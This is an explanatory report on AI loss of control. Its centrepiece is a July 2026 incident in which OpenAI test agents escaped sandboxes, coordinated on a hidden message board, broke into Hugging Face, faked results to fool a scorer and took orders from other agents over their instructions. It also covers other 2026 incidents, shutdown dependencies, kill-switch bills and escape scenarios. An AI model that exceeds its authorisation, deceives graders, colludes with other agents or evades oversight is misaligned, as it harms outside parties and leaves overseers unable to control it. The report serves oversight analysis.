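This argument is good when agents can reach a model only through an interface that applies every safety measure to every request. Shlegeris largely accepts it, and doubts that internal rogue deployment is much of a problem if agents can do their jobs that way. But it would be a serious problem if they do a lot of research with direct access to weights.

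Even so, stealing a model's weights and running the model without safeguards are not equally hard. A thief who has reached the weights still has to get an enormous file out of the building, past whatever limits the developer has set. Running a model without safeguards may not require access to the weights file. In Anthropic's case with the contractors, the weights were still in their proper place, but the filters and logs around them were missing. For unreleased models, OpenAI's framework lists encryption, logging and approval by several people to protect the weights, and separate limits on who may send requests, and how many, to protect the interface. A company could protect the weights well and still leave the interface poorly protected.

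The separation may also be getting harder to maintain. Training changes a model's weights, so whoever or whatever runs it needs access to them, and AI is doing more of this research. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Developers have not said how often agents get direct access to weights during this work. Shlegeris thought in 2024 that if agents had full access and plenty of chips, it would be very hard to rule out internal rogue deployments with simple monitoring. Monitoring has become more thorough since then, but models have also become more capable.

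### Has an AI on its owner's hardware escaped?

An AI running without oversight in its developer's data centre probably doesn't count as out of control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the developer can regain control by switching it off as soon as somebody notices.

OpenAI's framework uses the EU Code's lower bar, the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Nobody directs an unnoticed run or can correct it. The developer could shut it down, but has no reason to. It is arguable whether this means the developer can't "reliably" shut it down, and that probably depends on how good the developer is at finding such runs.

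The word "escape" fits this case badly, because the AI is still inside the data centre, much as an embezzler still works at the bank. The developer can shut the AI down, but has to discover the problem first. By then the AI could have altered the code or training of the next model, or done harm over whatever network connections it has, and cutting the power would not undo any of this. It could also have used the time to copy its weights out of the data centre.

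## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: what got out and what stayed

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. As far as the published accounts show, the models behind the agents ran on OpenAI's own systems throughout. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eleven days later.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access and was supposed to work alone. The sandboxes could reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages, so that agents could install the tools they needed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used this store to leave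 messages for one another, and then got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in groups, and never meant to release it.

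| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| June 26 – July 5 | Took administrator control of the package store and overloaded it | On-call staff advised on June 27 that the test need not stop; OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 |
| July 7–10 | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | OpenAI had rebuilt the store and restarted its tests |
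| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and said so publicly |

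### A test that some agents could not pass

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 for which no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the flaw that the task specifies.

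Agents rarely gave up on such tasks. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to search its surroundings for another way to pass, and so to find the board.

The two main accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI (2026) said it was the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret code that proved a task was complete. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the code the wrong way. They hoped to find a way to fool the scorer at Hugging Face.

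OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the code and passed, so the agents' hack of another company was, in OpenAI's words, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so the two accounts are compatible. The researchers didn't check these labels closely. None of the seven motives on their list involves escaping from OpenAI's machines. The agents wanted a better score on a test taking place inside the company.

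### What crossed the boundary

The effects of the agents' actions went furthest. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The agents also used four accounts on four other services and took over a customer's program hosted by the cloud company Modal.

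The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and collected passwords and keys for its databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging. They copied some private test data into public Hugging Face datasets and brought a private 731-megabyte file back into OpenAI's test environment. Hugging Face said it had found no sign of changes to its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

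The agents' notes crossed between sandboxes, but most stayed on the message board, which was on OpenAI's own network. Wijk and colleagues estimate that only a small minority of the communication went through outside services, such as files that one agent left for another in a Hugging Face dataset.

Some agents also gained authority over others, although nobody at OpenAI had given it to them. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. In the sample of 100, 25 agents joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work.

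OpenAI's technical report describes how the company locked down the weights after the incident, but does not state whether an agent had copied them. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach.

### How the effort outlasted single agents

The message board kept much of what agents had learned, even after their tasks ended.

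The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. After seven hours it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget asked for its notes. The first agent replied with a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent skipped the work already done and began assigning jobs to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

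Some of the board's projects required more than one agent. For example, an agent could learn how the scorer behaved only by finishing its own task, which ended its run, so only other agents could benefit from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with plenty of budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

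When OpenAI rebuilt the package store on July 6, it wiped the agents' earlier board, though its security leaders had not understood what the board was. Agents built a new one by July 8, using a different method. OpenAI points out that the model running these agents had been in training while the earlier board existed. In one of the training runs that produced the model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over time because agents that shared information this way sometimes earned higher rewards. The habit was probably in the model's weights by then, so wiping the store could not remove it.

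Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of the package store again. The leftover files and a new agent with the same kind of test to pass were enough to regain this access, even though no hidden program had been kept running there in the meantime.

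The collective also had weaknesses. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to wait. At about 01:30 on July 12, hundreds of agents, a large share of the total, stopped at the same moment. They included all eleven that the researchers' analysis had picked out as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unrelated process killed them, but don't know. Activity fell sharply afterwards, though the effort could survive the loss of any one agent. A developer that controls the inference servers can deliberately stop that many agents at once.

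### How control returned

Hugging Face's defenders acted first, cutting off the agents' access on July 13. Some agents noticed that their stolen keys no longer worked and told the board. OpenAI knew nothing of this, and its tests ran for six more days while agents turned to the company's own research network.

The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity around the package store, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in.

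OpenAI then contained the test before shutting down the model. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The same day, the company blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes' outgoing connections. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down its weights. On July 25, OpenAI halted all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

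The last discovery shows how hard such a search can be. OpenAI owned or rented every machine involved and had the whole company working on the problem, yet it took ten days from the alert to find a version that was running openly. Finding copies on strangers' servers would take longer.

But nothing suggests that OpenAI was ever unable to stop the model. It either failed to notice what was happening or noticed and did not act. Word from the team that saw agents using a message board in late May did not reach the people who handled the outage in July. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and let the test go on. The monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which OpenAI already used on much of its other internal work, did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents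 breached Hugging Face. That is probably right, although OpenAI knew what to look for when it checked.

The incident meets the EU Code's low threshold for loss of control, because for days nobody could reliably direct the agents. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI always had a clear way to regain control. It also closely resembles Shlegeris's internal rogue deployment, except that OpenAI itself had left out the safety measures.

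### Was it "rogue"?

According to many headlines, the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed in Scientific American: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought the system had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is accurate if it means that the model behaved far outside what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. Hobbhahn adds that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

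Nobody had published the agents' instructions or reasoning when the two spoke to the magazine, and later evidence counts against Woodward's first point. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often acknowledged that they were breaking these limits. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra."

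A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. So the models could recognise the problem and sometimes acted on it. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A search of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

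Woodward's second point, that this was cheating, has held up better. The agents put great effort into deception, and about 7% of the records contain commands or results that an agent had faked. All the fakes that the researchers found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. The agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Many did things that could help only other agents. Nobody had asked for this in the test, but OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings and thinks the habit spread from there.

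Hobbhahn's description therefore fits the evidence better than Woodward's. It can still be true if the agents didn't want freedom and only wanted a passing score for themselves and their peers.

### Should OpenAI have to prove that no copy left?

Soon after the incident became public, a newsletter post titled *but have the weights left the server* demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of the AI was running on someone else's computer. The post conceded that such a copy didn't seem very likely, but wanted developers to provide this evidence after every escape from a sandbox. It argued that other dangerous industries have to make a rigorous case that they are safe and can't just be "pretty sure". One reader proposed that lawmakers make independent access to the records a condition of operating at this scale.

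Another reader replied that a copy would need more than 100 gigabytes of fast memory, and that the owner of such a machine would notice. This objection is weak because a copy could run on a server that someone had rented for it, and companies often take days to detect an intruder.

A better objection is that sandboxes are usually separate from inference servers, so an escaped agent is hardly closer to the weights than an outside hacker. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face is not evidence about the weights and gives no new reason to ask for proof.

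The events of July 19 weaken that argument. By then agents had left their sandboxes and become administrators of a cluster inside OpenAI's research network. They had also read 956 secrets, such as keys, from one of the company's stores, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say whether any of these could have helped the agents reach the weights. They may well not have, but the agents already had more access than an ordinary outsider.

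A copy is also unlikely because the weights would not have helped any agent pass ExploitGym, and the files would have been much larger than anything the agents are known to have moved. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is 731 MB, and the weights of Kimi K3 are more than 2,000 times that size. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its own models, but the research model's weights were surely far larger than 731 MB.

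By the post's standard, "unlikely" should not be enough. The existing outside review can't give a firmer answer. OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at the period up to July 13, which excludes the later takeover of the research cluster, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

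ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Publishing the agents' records would help researchers understand their behaviour, but those records show what each agent did from its sandbox and contain little about who opened the files containing the weights.

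Logs of access to the weights and of outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them would be more direct evidence, provided that the agents could not have altered those logs. Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere in the world, but a developer with good logs should be able to tell whether a very large file left a particular set of machines in a particular fortnight, and let an outsider check. Asking for this evidence is reasonable, and OpenAI's 37-page report would have been an obvious place to provide it.

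Whether the weights got out is a separate question from whether the agent program did. A copy of that program on an outside computer could have kept using OpenAI's models. OpenAI ended this possibility for the research model when it halted inference on July 25, but it could not do the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has paying customers. No published account suggests that such a copy was running, though a search for escaped weights would not find one.

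### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to IST, it found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations. They involved three models and six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest was in April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for months.

Claude reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open by mistake when setting up the environment, so it did not have to break through any barrier. Its instructions said that the environment was simulated and had no connection. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package under a name that some setup instructions had told developers to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 had reasoned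 that on the real internet this would be an attack and "not okay", but then decided that everything around it was staged, and continued.

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access, so there was no barrier to break. The institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by an agent running on Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent used invented identities to try to get harmful code into an open-source project.

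The three cases differ in how the agents reached outside systems. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, Anthropic's used a connection that was there by mistake, and the institute's had permission to be online. Better sandboxes would have helped most in the first two cases. In the third, the agent misused access it was supposed to have, and an agent working for an ordinary customer could do the same.

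IST places all three incidents at level 2 of its 0–5 warning scale. At this level, the behaviour has moved from test environments to real systems, and separate incidents point to the same warning sign, in this case acquiring resources without authorisation. IST also found that in all three, the testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some way to reach the internet.

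IST considers the British case the most worrying, although it caused no known harm, because the agent combined hacking with an attempt to manipulate a person. Ranked by damage, the Hugging Face case would come first. IST's rating dates from August 6, almost three weeks before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their full accounts. At that point IST knew that the agents had collaborated, but not that about 1,200 had done so or that a second model had reused what the first left behind.

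Developers can also try to change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI wants an agent to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible, so it is expanding its use of automated graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. It is also building training exercises meant to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" on the message board. A simpler change is to run a model with the agent program and standing instructions used for ChatGPT, which the agents in July did not have. In OpenAI's early experiments on ExploitGym, this could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even a drop of that size leaves some risk when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once, because one agent's discovery can spread to the rest.

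## Power, chips and people: what an AI depends on and who can switch it off

OpenAI could halt its agents in July 2026 because it controlled the servers that ran their models. The agents also depended on a power company for electricity, on technicians to replace broken parts, and on somebody to pay the bills. Every AI system needs people to do these things, wherever it runs. Whether these people can stop a system depends on how soon it stops without what each of them provides, and on whether they know when to withdraw it.

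### What keeps inference running

| What inference needs | Who controls it | How soon its loss stops the system |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The grid operator and the site's operator | At once without backup; with generators, when the fuel runs out, often after a day or more |
| Cooling | The site's operator | Minutes to hours |
| Network connections | Telecom companies and the site's operator | At once for agents elsewhere, but not for work that stays in the building |
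| Working chips and spare parts | The site's technicians and a few manufacturers | One fault can stop a single server; a large site declines over months or years |
| Staff | The site's operator | An hour or so in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months |
| Payment | Whoever owns or rents the machines | When the host stops giving credit |

Cutting off the grid doesn't immediately stop a typical large data centre. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel, though these times vary between sites. Ireland's energy regulator now requires new data centres to provide their own generating capacity. The more power a site can generate, the less effect disconnecting it from the grid has, and the more a shutdown depends on cutting the power inside the site.

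Loss of cooling can stop a data centre even if the chips still have power. In August 2023 a dip in the mains voltage stopped some of the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Australia. According to the company's review, the night shift of three people was too small to restart them in time, and Microsoft had to switch off some servers to prevent damage. It then increased the night shift to seven.

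Broken hardware takes much longer to stop a large system. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. They attributed about 78% of these, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips would fill 2,048 eight-chip servers, so the average time between faults for one server was:

2,048 servers × 54 days ÷ 327 faults ≈ 338 days

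At that rate, a copied model on a single eight-chip server would run for about eleven months between hardware faults. A site with 100,000 chips would have a fault roughly every 40 minutes, but each would affect only a tiny part of the site. Even if nobody repaired anything and every fault permanently disabled a server, half the site would still be working after nearly eight months. The real decline would probably be slower, because a restart clears some faults. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and only three needed significant work by people.

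Chip manufacturers have even less immediate power over a running system. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could restrict new supplies fairly easily. But the chips already in data centres would keep working.

Cutting the network is quick and does not damage the machines. It would stop an agent working in a customer's office, which needs replies from the inference server to take each step. But a rogue deployment inside the data centre might continue if its agent program and sandbox were in the same building.

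Cutting off an AI's money is a less certain way to control it. A copy on a rented server loses the server if the rent goes unpaid, but a model with enough paying customers covers its own costs. If a copy runs on a hacked server, the server's owner pays for the electricity without knowing what it is used for.

### The steps of a shutdown

Switching off an AI takes several steps. Someone has to notice the problem, identify the machines involved, have the authority to stop them, act before the harm is done, accept the consequences of the shutdown, and confirm that nothing is still running. If any step fails, the AI can keep running.

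| Step | One known building | Many sites with different owners | Essential services rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often the weakest step | Each owner may see only a small part | Good service may hide the problem |
| Identify the machines | Easy; at worst, all of them | Hard if copies are hidden | Usually easy |
| Have the authority | The operator has it | No single person or government may have it | The operator has it, but others may object |
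| Act in time | Minutes after a decision | As slow as the slowest owner | Delayed until a replacement is ready |
| Bear the cost | Lost revenue and research | Falls on owners who gain little | May include injuries and deaths |
| Confirm | Possible with good records | May be impossible | Possible, but people will press for a restart |

When a misaligned AI stays in a single building, people are most likely to fail by not noticing the problem. In July, the decisive alert at OpenAI took eleven days to come, while the response took only hours. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had described this weakness a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. They found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and that developers and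 governments had not agreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs.

The authority to stop a model can also be unclear inside one company. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An engineer on the night shift might be able to stop a model but not know whether the situation justified doing so. The researchers recommend that developers decide in advance how to escalate a loss of control, and hold regular exercises. They also want governments to track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents.

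Running in many buildings does not by itself make a system hard to stop. Leading models already do this, and their developers can stop them because they control the software on all the servers. It becomes much harder when the sites have different owners. Suppose 40 owners each have an unauthorised copy on their machines, and each has an independent 95% chance of stopping it within a day of a warning. The chance that all 40 succeed is:

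0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, two copies would survive the first day, and they might be able to make more. More copies would be likely to survive if some owners were in countries whose governments ignored the warning.

It is especially hard for one government to convince another that a model is gone. Training a frontier model leaves copies of its weights on many chips, as well as versions saved during training. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem, partly because the developer might secretly keep a copy, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider. Governments that don't trust each other's monitoring could power down their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors check. This would confirm that those chips were off, but it would stop all the useful work they had been doing, and the inspectors would learn nothing about chips they didn't know of.

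Stopping a model that helps run hospitals or a power grid could hurt people within hours, while the harm from leaving it on might be uncertain and further off. A tested replacement would help more than a better off switch. If the grid that supplies a data centre depends on the AI running there, operators also need a way to run the grid without the AI before they cut the power.

### Does dependence on people keep an AI under control?

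Some people argue that AI will remain controllable as long as it needs human labour. In the simplest version of this argument, an AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and only people can provide all of them. An AI that killed these people or lost their cooperation would soon stop running. Until machines can maintain themselves, the AI therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive, and people can refuse to keep it running.

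In 2023 Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that control of the physical world matters more than intelligence. According to passages that readers quoted in the newsletter's comments, Lee accepted that intelligence helps anyone trying to take over the world. But a takeover also requires workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

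Lee considers an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers that sets out to build an army. It would need large factories, which require permits in most developed countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factories were for. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years and attract attention. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy weapons needed to win a global war. Lee concludes that any group outside a government that tried this would be stopped long before it became a global threat.

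Other readers replied that an AI could get people to act for it. It could earn money from remote work and hire people in distant cities, or break into someone's email and blackmail them. One reader pointed to Amazon's warehouses, where workers already follow software instructions about what to pack. Lee's side called these good examples but struggled to see how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would lead to taking over the world.

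The army example is a good argument against a quick conquest, but a much weaker argument that people could switch the AI off. Keeping an AI running takes technicians, electricians and accountants doing their normal jobs, rather than a secret factory or suspicious recruits. A technician replacing a faulty part usually can't tell which model the server runs, let alone what that model is trying to achieve. People can't refuse to help a misaligned AI unless they know it is misaligned, and they have no reason to check if it does useful work and hides its aims.

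*Can we just pull the plug?* is a related reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It argues that companies are reluctant to turn off systems that earn them money. When AI companies saw their models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as an artificial test or a model too incompetent to succeed. MIRI also expects an AI smarter than people to hide its plans until it is too late to respond. By then it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, smaller copies on stolen computers, or a place in a hostile state's data centre. It might also have found computers that people would be unwilling to turn off.

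After the July incident, OpenAI halted its unreleased research model but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only weak evidence for the point about revenue, because customers use Sol with safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test. The incident also shows that noticing late isn't always fatal, though MIRI's argument is about an AI that would use the delay to make sure nobody could stop it.

Lee thinks it more sensible to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure than to try to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. One reader suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another would allow repair robots, but only if an on-site operator supervised them, with at most ten robots per operator. The first reader objected that inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot much more easily than a hidden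 wireless connection. Either rule would have to apply worldwide, and, as a third reader complained, giving up so much automation would cost a great deal.

Such rules would preserve people's ability to withhold repairs, though that ability becomes less valuable as robots improve. Even without repair robots, someone would have to decide to stop the repairs, and that decision may take months to have much effect. An order to the company running the servers would work faster.

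### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill in the US House of Representatives would let the federal government give such an order. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The sponsors cited the break-in, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. The break-in therefore can't have been the original reason for the bill.

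The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. These abilities are the switch in the bill's name. As introduced, the bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The department would review both definitions every year.

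The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures that a company could use when there was a credible risk of an incident. The company might slow inference, give the system fewer chips, disable one of its abilities, or move the services that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Moving services to a backup would make a shutdown less disruptive, although an earlier version of the same model might have the same fault.

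Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The bill counts four kinds, all "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
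- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that subverts monitoring, changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. A system could do any of these without causing harm or being copied outside the data centre. The supermarket agent's weekend of bad orders might well count under the bill if the model behind it was large enough, though California's law would not cover it.

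After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through audits, inspections or technical data. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

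These powers would help most with having the authority to shut a system down and confirming that it has stopped. They would help much less with detecting an incident, because a company can't report one it has missed. The Secretary could also give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so there would be no emergency power to act on one that seems about to happen.

It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the July break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. The government might reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define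 "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test fell under that term.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) cautions that the law would still rely on private companies to cooperate. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, models might resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. The daily fines give a company a reason to cooperate but no power over machines it doesn't own. For example, the developer of an open-weight model could obey an order by closing its own service, but everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

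The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists twelve cosponsors as of October 19, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on November 18. He wants the bill to pass before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill.

A Senate proposal has also stalled. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan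 committee to study the risks first. Kennedy thought another study would cause more delay. Paul's worry is reasonable for a broad mandate, but Lieu's bill is much narrower because few companies could meet its thresholds.

The US government already has some power to interrupt access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This worked without a special shutdown law, but it too depended on there being a known company to order.

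### What governments could do about an AI spread across the internet

No single company could switch off an AI if copies of it were running on thousands of machines whose owners didn't know about them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise on what a government could do then. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

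*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses that one government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option for shutting down an AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics over a very wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The pulses could also damage the power grids, hospitals and communications that people would need to recover. Barnett adds that some data centres are shielded against such pulses, so a copy of the AI might keep running in one of them while the area around it had no power.

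Another option is to shut down the global internet, perhaps by interfering with the protocols that connect its networks. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which summarises Vermeer's work, says that the number of cables and the internet's built-in redundancy could make this practically impossible. A partial shutdown might slow the spread of copies of the AI, but it would not stop those already running. It would also interrupt payments, deliveries and the communications of the people trying to find the copies.

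The remaining option is to use specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue AI. This would probably do the least immediate damage, but the rogue AI might try to turn the tool to its own advantage. The defenders would also have to trust a new AI system just after losing control of another.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of the three reliable. Each had massive uncertainties, could cause catastrophic collateral damage, and faced severe practical obstacles. A government would want to be very sure of the threat before causing that much damage, and an AI that hid its activities could make it hard to be sure in time.

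Physical force works better against an AI in a data centre whose location is known. The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 that Amazon could not restore access to its cloud services in Bahrain and part of the United Arab Emirates after war damage. But an attack that disables a data centre also cuts off its other users, and it does not stop copies of the AI running at unknown locations.

### How governments could lose the option

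In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes several ways governments could gradually lose the ability to restrain AI without any AI escaping. Smuggling and ordinary sales could put too many chips where governments can't track them, and governments might stockpile chips themselves if they expected a ban. Training could spread across many small sites. Rival states might refuse inspections, especially of military data centres, and AI companies could use their growing wealth to lobby against limits.

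Some of these changes would be easier to undo than others. Barnett rates companies' influence and a refusal of inspections as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The stages also affect each other. For example, more untracked chips would make advances in training on small clusters more dangerous.

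Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, fitting new ones with tamper-resistant devices that report their location, and keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. Small customers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures would make it harder for a copied model to find an unmonitored host. They would do less to stop a rogue deployment inside a large data centre, where it would have even more chips to use. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

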